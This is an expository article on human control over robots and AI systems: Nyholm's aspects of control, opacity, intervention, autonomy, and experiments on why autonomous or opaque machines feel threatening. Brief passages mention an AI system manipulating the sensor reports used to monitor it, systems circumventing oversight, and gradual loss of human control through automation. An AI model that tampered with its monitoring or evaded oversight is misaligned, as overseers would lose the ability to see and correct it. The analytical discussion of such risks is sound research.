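# Human control over robots and AI: limited understanding, limited intervention and growing autonomy

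## What controlling a machine involves

Control over a machine is the ability to make it do what one wants. This includes understanding the machine, monitoring it, changing what it does and stopping it. People can lose control because they cannot know how the machine works, because its design gives them no way to intervene, or because it increasingly determines its own behavior while it runs. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawmakers work on this problem, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

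The worry about losing control of machines is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

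### Robots, AI systems and autonomy

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. An AI system doesn't need a body. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) defines it as an engineered system that builds, maintains and uses a knowledge model to carry out set tasks "for which no algorithmic process is provided", meaning that nobody has written out the steps. *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson and Theodorou, 2019) defines AI much more broadly, as the capacity to turn perception into action in something people built on purpose, which includes a thermostat. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about control, because a thermostat's owner can quickly learn everything that matters about it.

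Many AI systems contain a learned model. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs are right often enough, but nobody picks the individual settings. A factory arm that repeats one programmed weld is a robot with no learned model. A chatbot is an AI system with no body, while a delivery robot that recognises kerbs and pedestrians through a camera is both a robot and an AI system.

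An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings. According to Nyholm, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ranks agents by sophistication: some give a fixed reaction to a fixed stimulus, some also consult a model of the world, and some improve with experience. Philosophers usually require much more before they call something an agent. But even the computer scientist's broader definition raises questions of control, because a system that improves with experience may no longer behave as it did when its owner last checked it.

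A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it decides what to do while running, without human input. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) similarly define it as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act towards a goal "without external control". For their experiment, they described a household robot called VIVA to German students in two versions, which had the same body and differed mainly in who started each action. In one, VIVA moves through the flat and drives to its charging station on command. In the other, it moves independently, proposes activities and decides when to charge.

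Researchers do not use the word "autonomy" consistently. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that some papers treat robot autonomy as a lack of user control and others as a sophisticated mental faculty. A finding that people hesitate to interact with a robot could therefore mean either that they dislike losing control or that the robot's intelligence threatens them. If autonomy means a lack of user control, it also becomes true by definition that autonomy reduces control. The definition in terms of human input avoids this problem by leaving open whether it does.

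### Nyholm's account of control

Nyholm starts with the example of a car. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, while a passenger who tells a willing chauffeur where to go controls it indirectly. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver can control the car in rain and when tired, but a poor driver can do so only in good conditions. Robustness is often a problem with AI systems too, because people may control them well in a laboratory but much less well outside it.

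Direct control is not always better. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. A passenger says "stop" on a motorway, and the car halts in the middle of the traffic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy calls this explicit control and contrasts it with implicit control, where the system uses common sense to interpret the order. But the paper argues that the more freedom a system has to interpret requests, the harder it is to predict, and that people cannot reliably control what they cannot predict.

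A person can perhaps control a machine without predicting everything it does. A passenger cannot predict which lane a good chauffeur will choose, but she hardly loses control of the journey because of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes people as holding control at different levels, where losing it at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The passenger leaves the choice of lane to the chauffeur but still decides the destination. To keep that control, she needs some way to notice that the car is heading for the wrong town and some way to turn it round.

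Nyholm separates out these needs in a list of five aspects of control:

- the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- one understands it, in more or less detail;
- one can monitor it;
- one can intervene, more or less precisely, often and easily;
- one can change, update or stop it.

A person who had all five aspects in full, across a wide range of circumstances, would have the most control possible. Nyholm also raises the separate ethical question of whether anyone should want that much control over every kind of machine. Usually people have only some of the aspects, and those only to a degree. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, the first such death, while a safety driver was on board. On Nyholm's reading, the driver seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent it. A person can be responsible for monitoring a machine and intervening,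 but be unable to do either well enough when needed.

### A robot on the pavement

Different people can also hold different aspects of control. Suppose a delivery robot stops across a narrow pavement and blocks a woman with a pram.

The robot's maker knows the most about how the machine works in general, but the least about this particular robot's situation at this minute. Its engineers have the software and training data and can change both, so they can try to make next month's robots leave a gap. But even they may be unable to explain why this robot stopped here. Steimers and Schneider note that very complex models make it very difficult to follow how the algorithm reaches a decision, and therefore to find the faulty part. Simpler models that a person can understand are often less accurate.

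Bryson and Theodorou are more optimistic about what makers can do, arguing that designers can fairly easily restrict which parts of a system its own learning may alter. For example, a car's model of current traffic keeps updating itself, but it does not alter the separate model of the roads or directly control whether the car moves. On this view, a maker can limit what a learned model affects without understanding how it works inside. Both claims can be true. A maker can cap the delivery robot's speed and keep it off the road while having little idea what its camera model responds to. But such limits do not prevent bad decisions within them. The robot can stay within every limit and still block the pavement so that the pram cannot pass.

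The operator is the firm that runs the robots. One of its employees might sit in an office, see through a robot's camera and be able to order it to stop, reverse or come home. She can monitor the robot and intervene, but she cannot change its model, and she may know no better than anyone else what in the picture made it halt. Her control is also not very robust, because she loses it when the mobile signal drops or when five other robots are stuck at the same time.

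The woman with the pram has the clearest view of the situation but the least control over it. The robot may even be doing what its operator wants, such as waiting until the way ahead is clear, rather than what she wants. If there is a phone number on the lid, she can ring it. Otherwise she can only intervene physically. Discover Magazine's *Humans and our alarming fear of robots* describes people who kick food-delivery robots or pull off their flags as stunts to film and post online. A shove is a minimal form of intervention, since it doesn't let her decide where the robot goes next.

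Every aspect of control exists at least partly somewhere in this story, but nobody on the pavement has all of them. Nyholm warns that many people may each have a small measure of control while nobody has the maximum, and that they may not belong to any well-run organisation with a clear division of responsibilities. The question of whether the robot is under human control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who has control and over what.

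### How the sources of lost control compound

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow its workings or reasons. Opacity keeps that person from understanding the system and also makes it harder to monitor, because a video image of a stationary robot is little use to an employee who cannot tell whether the robot is waiting or has malfunctioned. A design that limits intervention takes away the ability to steer or stop the system.

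Autonomy is different because by itself it removes none of the five aspects of control. The chauffeur acts with a great deal of autonomy, and the passenger is still in control. But autonomy makes direct control indirect, and indirect control depends much more heavily on the other aspects. The passenger has to be able to notice a wrong turn and say so, and the chauffeur has to respond.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes nearly the same point in safety-engineering terms. It analyzes a loop in which a controller acts on a process and monitors it through sensors. When an AI system in that process acts autonomously of the controller, the potential for loss of control is higher if the controller cannot see the action or cannot correct it. The paper also describes how autonomy can create opacity, since an AI system with enough information about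 its own monitoring might manipulate what the sensors report. The paper analyzes possible causes but does not measure how often they occur.

If the employee can tell why the robot stopped on the pavement and can reverse it, its autonomy delays the woman with the pram by half a minute. If the employee can't tell why it stopped, she has no good reason to reverse it, and if she has no command to reverse it, she can only watch on her screen as the woman steps into the road.

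Compounding can also happen over years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which firms automate one task after another, each time for a sensible saving of time or money. Each gain makes them more dependent on the systems, and the pace of business outruns what people can comprehend, until the humans nominally in charge no longer manage much. The machines do not have to rebel for this to happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls this kind of loss of control passive, because decisions become too complex or opaque for effective oversight. It uses "active" for cases where systems circumvent or oppose oversight.

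### Where the grouping comes from

Each of the three sources has a large literature, but work that covers them together is much harder to find. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), an early experiment on public reactions to autonomous robots, showed American participants a video of robots presented either as autonomous and capable of disregarding human commands or as capable only of following them. The experiment is about autonomy but partly involves intervention, since a command may fail on a robot that can disregard commands. The comparison does not separate the two, and it does not address understanding. A previous study by the same group (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues) examined robots' humanlike appearance and their ability.

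Later work comes closer to listing limited understanding, limited intervention and growing autonomy as causes of lost control. Nyholm's list includes understanding and intervention, but as parts of control rather than causes of its loss. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* describes "AI anxiety" as unease at a perceived loss of control, and divides it into worries about learning to use AI, fear of losing one's job, misconceptions about how independently AI operates, and a sense that the systems are opaque and unpredictable. These categories are related to the three factors but not the same. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* comes closest, because it mentions autonomous action that nobody can see or correct, which combines all three, but it does not list them as causes.

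No single text seems to have introduced opacity, limited intervention and growing autonomy as a set, so it is fairer to treat them as a convenient grouping. Research on explanation and on interpretability (the attempt to read a learned model's internal workings) addresses opacity. Safety engineers and people who study how to correct or shut down AI systems have worked on intervention. Research on human-robot interaction and older research on automation deal with autonomy.

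One survey suggests that limited understanding and growing autonomy are separate issues, at least in the public's mind. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, asked 300 people how transparent and how autonomous they thought AI was. The correlation between the two answers was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who found AI hard to understand were not noticeably more likely to think of it as autonomous. The survey did not separately measure whether people thought they could intervene.

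### Actual and perceived control

Perceived control is how much control a person believes they have. They may have more or less than they believe, as the delivery robot example shows.

| | Has control | Lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | The employee orders the robot to reverse, and it reverses. | The employee watches what she takes for live video, but the link froze a minute ago and her commands no longer arrive. |
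| Does not feel in control | A passer-by stands next to a working stop button and doubts that it will do anything. | A passer-by faces a robot with no button, no phone number and no response to speech. |

The mismatched cells need different fixes. The employee needs a warning that the link is dead, which would leave her better off even though she would feel less in control. The passer-by needs a clear label. The table is a little too neat, because understanding is one of Nyholm's five aspects of control, so a person who doubts a working button lacks some actual control as well as the feeling of it.

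People do not always want to feel in control. Adeline Chanseau of the University of Hertfordshire studied how much control people felt they had over a robot companion in four tasks. They felt more in control when the robot worked semi-autonomously, but they still preferred it to carry biscuits automatically. They considered booking a doctor's appointment the most critical task, and did not want the robot to choose the date because this made them feel infantilised.

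Understanding a machine also does not necessarily make people feel in control. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who rated AI as more transparent were slightly more likely to say that AI made important areas of their lives feel uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.12). This is weak evidence, because the effect is tiny and the question was about people's lives rather than any particular machine. Still, one would expect the opposite result if transparency reliably reassured people.

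The distinction also affects how to read experiments on fear of robots. The participants in the study by Złotowski and colleagues had no actual control over the robots in the video, whichever version they saw. The two groups differed in what they had heard about the robots' autonomy and ability to disregard commands, and that was enough to make robots in general seem more threatening.

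## Why losing control over machines feels threatening

People value control over machines partly because it is useful. Someone who can stop a robot lawnmower can keep it off the flower bed and away from a child's feet. But people also seem to value control for its own sake. The people in Chanseau's study who felt infantilised when a robot chose the date of their doctor's appointment weren't necessarily worried that it would choose a bad one. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, note that psychologists view human autonomy as an intrinsic motivation, meaning that people find governing themselves rewarding whatever else they gain by it. A machine that takes over a task and does it better could therefore still leave its owner with less autonomy than she wanted.

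This explains why people dislike losing control, but not why the loss should feel threatening. People have no control over most things, such as the colour of buses or other people's dishwashers, and this rarely bothers them.

### How low control turns uncertainty into threat

The usual explanation comes from cognitive appraisal theory, which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out in 1984. According to this theory, whether an event causes stress depends on what a person thinks it could do to her (primary appraisal) and whether she thinks she has the resources to cope with it (secondary appraisal). *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* (Yu, Li and Fan, 2023) divides primary appraisal into threat appraisal, which focuses on possible harm, and challenge appraisal, which focuses on possible gain or growth. A person can make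 both at once, so a high challenge score does not imply a low threat score.

Control mostly matters for the secondary appraisal, in which a person judges whether she can cope. Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards a woman with a pram. On a wide pavement she can steer round it, so she hardly thinks about it. On a narrow one, with a wall on one side and traffic on the other, the same robot at the same speed is a threat even if she doesn't expect it to hit her, because she can do nothing if it fails to stop. People who can correct a machine when it goes wrong don't need to know what it will do next, while people who can't intervene have to worry about every bad outcome they can't rule out.

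The theory also explains the dishwashers. Without anything at stake, there is nothing to cope with, and a lack of control makes little difference.

*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* (Liang and Du, 2026) uses an older scale to divide perceived control into two parts. Personal mastery is a person's belief that she can get what she wants. Perceived constraints are the external obstacles she believes she faces. An experienced programmer may have a strong sense of mastery but still face a tight constraint if her employer's scheduling software accepts no corrections, and teaching her more about AI would not help much with that constraint.

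### Realistic threat and identity threat

Researchers usually divide the threats that people perceive from machines into two kinds. Realistic threats are to people's safety, jobs or resources, and identity threats are to what people consider distinctively human. The distinction comes from integrated threat theory, which psychologists first developed to explain hostility between groups of people. Pauketat and colleagues use the theory's own term, "symbolic threat", for the second kind and include threats to human values and autonomy in it.

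Both kinds of worry appear when people describe robots in their own words. Ferrari describes an analysis of comments by 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, and many feared that the robots' presence would threaten human relations and identity.

Losing control over a machine can threaten both people's physical safety and their sense of human identity. A robot that ignores an order to stop may injure somebody, and it also unsettles the assumption that humans give the orders and machines follow them. It is difficult to treat "control" and "human identity" as competing explanations, because people may see being in charge as part of what makes humans distinctive.

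The questionnaires measure very different kinds of threat. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether AI made them scared that something would happen to them and, separately, whether it made them worry about society. Pauketat and colleagues asked about harm from AI, including to future generations. Yu and colleagues asked employees whether working with AI might reveal their weaknesses or threaten their self-esteem, and whether it seemed "long and tiresome". Liang and Du's questions were largely about careers. A score of 3 out of 7 on one scale therefore can't be compared with a 3 on another. Differences between groups within a single experiment are more informative.

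### Experiments on autonomy

In the video experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, the supposedly autonomous robots raised both realistic and identity threat. People who watched them also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat partly accounted for these attitudes, and realistic threat was often the stronger factor. This is some evidence that people worry more about what autonomous robots might do to their safety, jobs and resources than about what the robots imply about human nature.

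But the video did not separate autonomy from disobedience, and people may also have been reacting to how capable the robots seemed. Earlier work by Złotowski's group suggests that ability matters. Participants found a very humanlike android more threatening than a less humanlike robot if they had heard that robots could outperform people. When they had heard nothing about robots' ability, the difference was not significant.

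Pauketat and colleagues took more care to separate autonomy from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), two features that stories about AI often mix up. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, abandons its maths calculations, and decides to read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, it stays off until someone turns it on. Everyone then read about Corion's day at work and answered questions, including three about how harmful AI in general might be.

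The first experiment had 254 participants and varied only how autonomous Corion was described to be. One group rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other at 12, but the first group's rating of harm from AI was only about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, varied autonomy and sentience independently. Autonomy again slightly raised perceived harm in both, while sentience had no significant effect.

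None of the three experiments found that autonomy increased support for banning advanced AI. This is a little surprising, because people who saw AI as more harmful tended to support bans more (correlations between 0.45 and 0.58). The added worry may have been too small to change people's views on policy, or people may not think that a single assistant with an interest in wind justifies a ban.

Corion is also an odd test of lost control because, although it acts independently, nobody in the example tries and fails to stop it. A participant could easily think that its owner can just switch it off again.

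Zhao and colleagues used more ordinary products. In one experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a recommendation system in a shopping app that either needed instructions from users or did not. The average rating of threat to society was 3.31 out of 7 for the autonomous version and 2.66 for the other. The gap was only 0.21 points in an experiment with another 400 people and a banking chatbot called ChatBanker. One likely reason is that the descriptions hardly changed how autonomous the chatbot seemed. A third experiment, with 400 Americans and 397 people in China, used the shopping app again and found a gap of 0.48 points.

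These experiments also varied whose interests the AI served. Half of the participants read that it was designed to maximise the interests of users, and half that it served the app's developers or the bank. In the last experiment, participants rated the AI that served its developers almost a point higher on threat to society than the one that served users, twice the gap that autonomy produced. This difference in interests also had a larger effect than autonomy in the ChatBanker experiment, but a smaller one in the first ShopWise experiment.

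On Nyholm's account, this result also concerns control, because a shopping assistant that works for someone else does not follow its user's wishes, even if it waits for every instruction. People seem to find such an assistant at least as worrying as a machine that acts without being asked.

However, the autonomy comparison is flawed because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, their description of high autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy. A system that needs no instructions from users presumably has to learn about them in some other way. Some of the extra threat could therefore come from the thought of being watched, which people may dislike even when they can switch the system off.

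### An experiment on opacity

Yu and colleagues tested opacity with 375 people in China who had work experience. Participants read about a sales executive at a drinks company who works with an AI system to forecast weekly sales. In the opaque version, the system shows only its forecast. In the transparent version, it also shows information about how it produced the forecast. Participants noticed the difference, rating transparency at 2.0 out of 7 for the opaque version and 5.9 for the transparent one.

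The average threat rating was 2.92 for the opaque system and 2.65 for the transparent one. The difference is in the expected direction but small for such an obvious change in transparency. Both averages are well below the middle of the scale. The researchers expected the opaque system to seem more of a threat than a challenge, but participants saw it as much more of a challenge, with an average challenge rating of 4.80.

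Transparency had a much larger effect on trust, which rose from 3.97 to 5.48. Very little of that rise seems to have come from people feeling less threatened, since lower threat accounted for 0.09 points of a total effect of about 1.5 in the researchers' analysis. So people may prefer a system that explains itself for reasons that have little to do with fear. Their higher trust doesn't show that the explanations help them make better decisions.

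The reassurance also depended on how much people thought they knew about AI. Transparency noticeably reduced threat for those who rated their knowledge low. In the statistical model, the effect reached zero at a self-rating of about 5.2 out of 7, only slightly above the average of 4.9. Yu and colleagues interpret this as experts having a more realistic view of what a transparent system can do. That may be right, but people who rate their own knowledge highly aren't always experts.

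Yu and colleagues expected opacity to be threatening because an unpredictable system might make employees fear losing control at work. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants felt they had. The experiment therefore shows that opacity slightly raises threat, but not whether a loss of felt control is the reason.

### Intervention and algorithm aversion

Research on intervention has mostly looked at whether people will use a machine's advice, rather than how threatened they feel. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. It is not universal, and Yu and colleagues cite one study in which laypeople followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm. They cite another in which workers with more experience in a field were more averse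 to algorithmic advice. Experienced workers may be better at spotting bad advice, but they also have more to lose if an algorithm replaces their judgement, because they used to make the decision themselves.

The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether a little control would reduce this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. The size of the change they could make made surprisingly little difference.

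This suggests that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. It is also a clear example of perceived control differing from actual control. Someone allowed to move a forecast by a few points can do almost nothing to correct one that is badly wrong, yet that small power may be enough to make her accept the algorithm.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about threat, because people can refuse to use an algorithm without being afraid of it. Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups the same machine, with a working stop button for one group only, and asking both how threatened they felt.

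### How large the effects are

The table uses Cohen's d to compare the experiments that measured threat. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Pauketat and colleagues report the first value, and the others are calculated from the published averages, spreads and test statistics.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Threat to whom or what | Cohen's d |
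|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, experiment 1 | Assistant autonomous or not | People, from AI in general | 0.28 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, experiment 3 | Same, with sentience varied separately | People, from AI in general | 0.24 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, experiment 4 | Same, without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | People, from AI in general | 0.11 |
| Zhao and colleagues, study 2 | Shopping AI needs instructions or not | Society | 0.36 |
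| Zhao and colleagues, study 3 | Banking chatbot needs user input or not | Society | 0.12 |
| Zhao and colleagues, study 4 | Shopping AI, in the US and China | Society | 0.27 |
| Yu and colleagues | Sales forecast without or with an explanation | The employee | 0.21 |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had read about the more autonomous machine would feel more threatened about 53% of the time with a d of 0.11 and about 60% of the time with a d of 0.36, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

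All seven effects are in the same direction, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance, although the one for the banking chatbot could be. But the participants were reacting to a short text about a machine they would never meet. Facing a real robot that refuses to stop might well have a larger effect, though the effect might be smaller if the robot turned out to be slow and unintelligent.

### What surveys show

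Surveys can reach a more representative group of people, but their questions are often about harm rather than control. Pauketat and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of American adults in 2021, in which 51% thought that AI might harm them personally and 69% thought that it might harm people in the United States. Perceived harm had increased by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. These answers don't measure how much control people feel they have or how much they want. Someone can fully control the chatbot on her phone and still expect AI to harm other people.

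In their smaller survey, which was not representative, Zhao and colleagues did ask whether people felt that AI made important areas of their lives uncontrollable. The average answer was 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most reported very little loss of control. They rated the threat to themselves similarly low, at 1.89, but the threat to society higher, at 2.82. As in the representative survey, people were more worried about others than about themselves. Their worry about society may therefore not come mainly from experiences with their own machines.

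People who felt less control also felt more threatened. The correlation was 0.68 for threat to themselves and 0.55 for threat to society, much stronger than anything in the experiments. But these results are only correlational, so they don't show whether low control causes people to feel threatened. Frightened people might instead conclude that they have little control, or generally pessimistic people might give high answers to every question that begins with "because of AI".

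Liang and Du's student survey is also correlational. In early 2026 they questioned 548 humanities and social science students in China, recruited through teachers, student organisations and social networks. Students who believed they could manage AI-related changes in their studies and careers saw AI as less of a threat, but the link was weak once the researchers accounted for other factors (standardised coefficient −0.135). Perceived threat was more strongly linked to the belief that efforts to adapt to AI would not help (0.341) and to having too much to do (0.324).

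These students were thinking about the labour market, not about whether they could stop a machine. But their answers are relevant to the wider worry about AI, which is often about how it will affect people's lives rather than any one device.

### Rival explanations

People might feel threatened by machines for reasons other than a loss of control, such as fear of losing their jobs. In the survey of Chinese students, beliefs about careers predicted feelings of threat, which seems to support this explanation. But the threat questions included whether AI would reduce students' employment opportunities, so the link is not surprising. The experiment by Złotowski and colleagues is also of limited help, because its measure of realistic threat combined jobs with safety and resources. ShopWise is perhaps better evidence that people can feel threatened without fearing for their jobs, since few people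 are paid to choose their own purchases in a shopping app.

Physical danger can't be the whole explanation either. Sales-forecasting software and banking chatbots can't physically hurt anyone, yet opacity made the software seem more threatening, and a bank's self-interest did the same for the chatbots. Danger probably matters more for robots, since a person next to a factory arm has good reason to think about her physical safety before the place of humans in the world.

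Human uniqueness is harder to rule out as an explanation. If people mainly feared machines that resembled them, a machine with feelings should frighten them. The second experiment by Pauketat and colleagues varied only whether Corion was sentient, and sentience increased perceived harm, with an effect of 0.32. But participants also assumed that a sentient assistant was much more autonomous. When the later experiments stated separately whether Corion was autonomous, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared.

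This is consistent with autonomous machines being threatening because they are hard to control, but the experiments cannot rule out that they might be threatening because they do something that only people were supposed to do. Pauketat and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel more threatened when nonhumans have capacities that seem uniquely human than when they have capacities such as feeling pain, which chickens also have. Autonomy is one of the capacities that seem uniquely human.

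Fiction and news coverage explain where the fear comes from, while the other explanations concern what it is about. Pauketat and colleagues note that the first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which robots rebelled against humanity. People who have seen many such stories may have learned to connect independent machines with danger. Such stories can't by themselves explain the differences within the experiments, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so both groups should have seen about the same number of films. But they may explain why the word "autonomous" has any effect. A person who had grown up with stories about loyal, independent robots might have read about Corion and the breeze differently.

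News coverage may also change reactions over time. Sentience increased support for banning advanced AI in the second experiment, slightly reduced it in the third, and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that coverage after the release of ChatGPT could have caused the reversal in the third experiment, although they had also changed how they described sentience. The effect of autonomy on perceived harm, by contrast, kept the same direction throughout.

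When people simply say what they think about robots, control does not stand out. The London School of Economics's *What do we feel about robots* (2024) describes the school's research with 9,274 people in Britain and the United States, who listed their thoughts, feelings and behaviours towards robots in 28 areas of life. Their 149 distinct reactions fell into three categories: positive, negative and related to competence. People seem to ask whether a robot can help them, harm them and do its job well. A fear of losing control would presumably count as a negative reaction, but it was not a category of its own.

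Appraisal theory offers a way to reconcile these explanations. Jobs, safety and human uniqueness are things a person might lose, and control is her means of protecting them. A warehouse worker who hears that a robot may replace her will probably find the news more threatening if she has no say in the decision. Her fear is about both her job and control. On this view, control should matter more when more is at stake. An experiment could test this by varying both control and the stakes, which the experiments with Corion, ShopWise and the sales forecast did not do.

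### How much of the threat control explains

How much autonomy and opacity contribute to feelings of threat depends heavily on the method. When the effects in the table are converted into shares of variation, the descriptions of autonomy and opacity account for about 0.3% to 3% of the differences in how threatened participants felt. These percentages are low partly because the experiments changed only one paragraph of text, while participants had had years to form opinions about AI.

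Correlations give far higher figures. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, felt lack of control shares about 46% of its variation with threat to self and 30% with threat to society. These figures probably overstate the effect of control, given the usual difficulties of interpreting such surveys. Liang and Du explained 41.9% of the variation in students' perceived threat without using controllability, and 42.9% after adding it. That increase of one percentage point probably understates the effect, because some of the other factors, such as AI anxiety and experience with AI, may affect threat partly by changing how much control students feel.

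In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who thought of AI as more autonomous felt only slightly less in control, with a correlation of 0.16. Combined with the other published correlations, this implies that felt control could explain roughly 30% of the link between autonomy and threat to society, and about 46% of the link between autonomy and threat to self. These estimates assume that autonomy reduces felt control and that low control then causes threat, which the survey cannot establish. If that assumption is right, something other than felt control explains more than half of each link.

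Losing control is probably part of why machines feel threatening, but a smaller part than discussions of the subject often suggest. The strongest evidence, which comes from experiments, shows only that descriptions of autonomous or opaque machines make people feel slightly more threatened.

### Why a felt loss does not prove a real one

Corion, ShopWise and ChatBanker do not exist, so reading about them did not change how much control people had over their own phones and cars.

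Beliefs about who is in control can also go well beyond the evidence. Zhao and colleagues mainly studied conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society. Average agreement was 3.74 out of 7 among people who had read about the autonomous version and 2.83 among the others, so on average neither group agreed with the claims. A shopping assistant's need for fewer instructions is not evidence that a government is behind it. Zhao and colleagues argue that people who feel threatened look for an explanation, and that a secret plot is a simple one. Their experiments partly support this, since perceived threat to society accounted for some of the effect of autonomy in both ShopWise experiments but not in the one with ChatBanker.

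Some of these suspicions could be true of a real app. A shopping assistant may well collect more information than its users realise, and a person who feels uneasy about it might be right. But the strength of that unease is a poor guide to whether they are, so one would have to check what the app collects, who receives it and whether users can stop it.

Felt control can change when the machine stays the same. In Liang and Du's survey, students with too many demands on their time felt less able to manage AI-related changes, and those with better experiences of AI tools felt more able to. If overwork lowers felt control, a student who drops a course may feel more in control of what AI does to her future.

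## Limited understanding: why systems are opaque and what explanations restore

People can fail to understand a machine for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity. The owner may keep a system's workings secret. The workings may be public, but people may lack the training to read them. Or the system may be so large, and operate in such an unfamiliar way, that even a trained person with full access can't follow it.

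### Secrecy, training and scale

A bank has good reasons to keep its fraud detector secret, since fraudsters who knew how it worked could avoid it. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but most customers couldn't read it and would need an independent auditor to do so for them. Bryson and Theodorou don't think transparency has to mean publishing code, because doing so can overwhelm people with information without making it clearer who is responsible. They think what counts as transparent depends on who is looking and what that person needs to do.

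The woman whose pram is stuck behind a delivery robot faces all three obstacles, while the robot's maker faces only the last, which is the hardest to remove.

Suppose a robot follows the rule "stop if you would reach the obstacle within two seconds". If *s* is its speed in metres per second and *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the robot stops whenever 2*s* − *d* is greater than zero. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can check the rule and object to it.

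Now suppose that a network has learned to do the same thing. It computes two intermediate numbers, A = 3*s* + *d* and B = *s* + 2*d*, and stops the robot whenever A − B is greater than zero. At 1.5 metres per second and a distance of 2 metres, A is 6.5 and B is 5.5, so the robot stops, as it would under the rule. A higher A favours stopping, so the weight on distance in A, taken alone, would make the robot more likely to stop for an obstacle that is further away. This weight makes sense only together with B. Another network with A = 5*s* + *d* and B = 3*s* + 2*d* has different weights but behaves identically, so the 3 in the first network has no meaning on its own.

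If a model has only four weights, a person can work out its rule with a little algebra. Large language models have billions of weights, and the non-linear steps between their layers prevent anyone from reducing the calculation to one short formula. Training also does nothing to make the weights readable to a person.

### What opacity takes away

Someone who doesn't understand a machine may be unable to predict what it will do, notice its mistakes in time, or find out afterwards what caused them. The woman with the pram mainly needs to predict what the robot will do. The employee watching through its camera needs to notice its mistakes, and the engineers need to find the causes so that later robots don't make the same mistakes.

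Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson note in *Robot transparency* that even designers struggle to interpret their own robots' behaviour just by watching them.

Logs of what a system did help people find the causes of accidents. Bryson and Theodorou wrote in 2019 that after every fatal accident with a driverless car so far, newspapers had reported within a week what the car perceived, how it categorised this and what it was doing at the time. They argue that such logging is a design decision that lawmakers could require for other important AI systems. In their view, people need to know enough to hold someone accountable, but not necessarily to understand the whole system. For example, a log might record that a car classified a pedestrian as a shadow. Investigators could then start asking who tested the car, but they still wouldn't know what in the image caused the error.

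It is tempting to assume that whatever helps with one of these tasks also helps with the others. The experiments suggest otherwise.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct remedy is to use a model that people can read. Some of these models are point systems that a person can memorise. Others add up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so an expert can inspect the contributions one at a time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a case in which experts reading a model of pneumonia risk saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death, and suspected that it had learned a misleading pattern. Asthma patients had done better because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged asthma patients who needed that treatment.

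Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model also helps ordinary users. In their first experiment, 1,250 Americans estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Four groups saw predictions from a model that computed a price as a weighted sum of an apartment's features. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and its formula was either shown or hidden. All four groups saw the same predictions. A fifth group estimated prices for the same apartments without a model.

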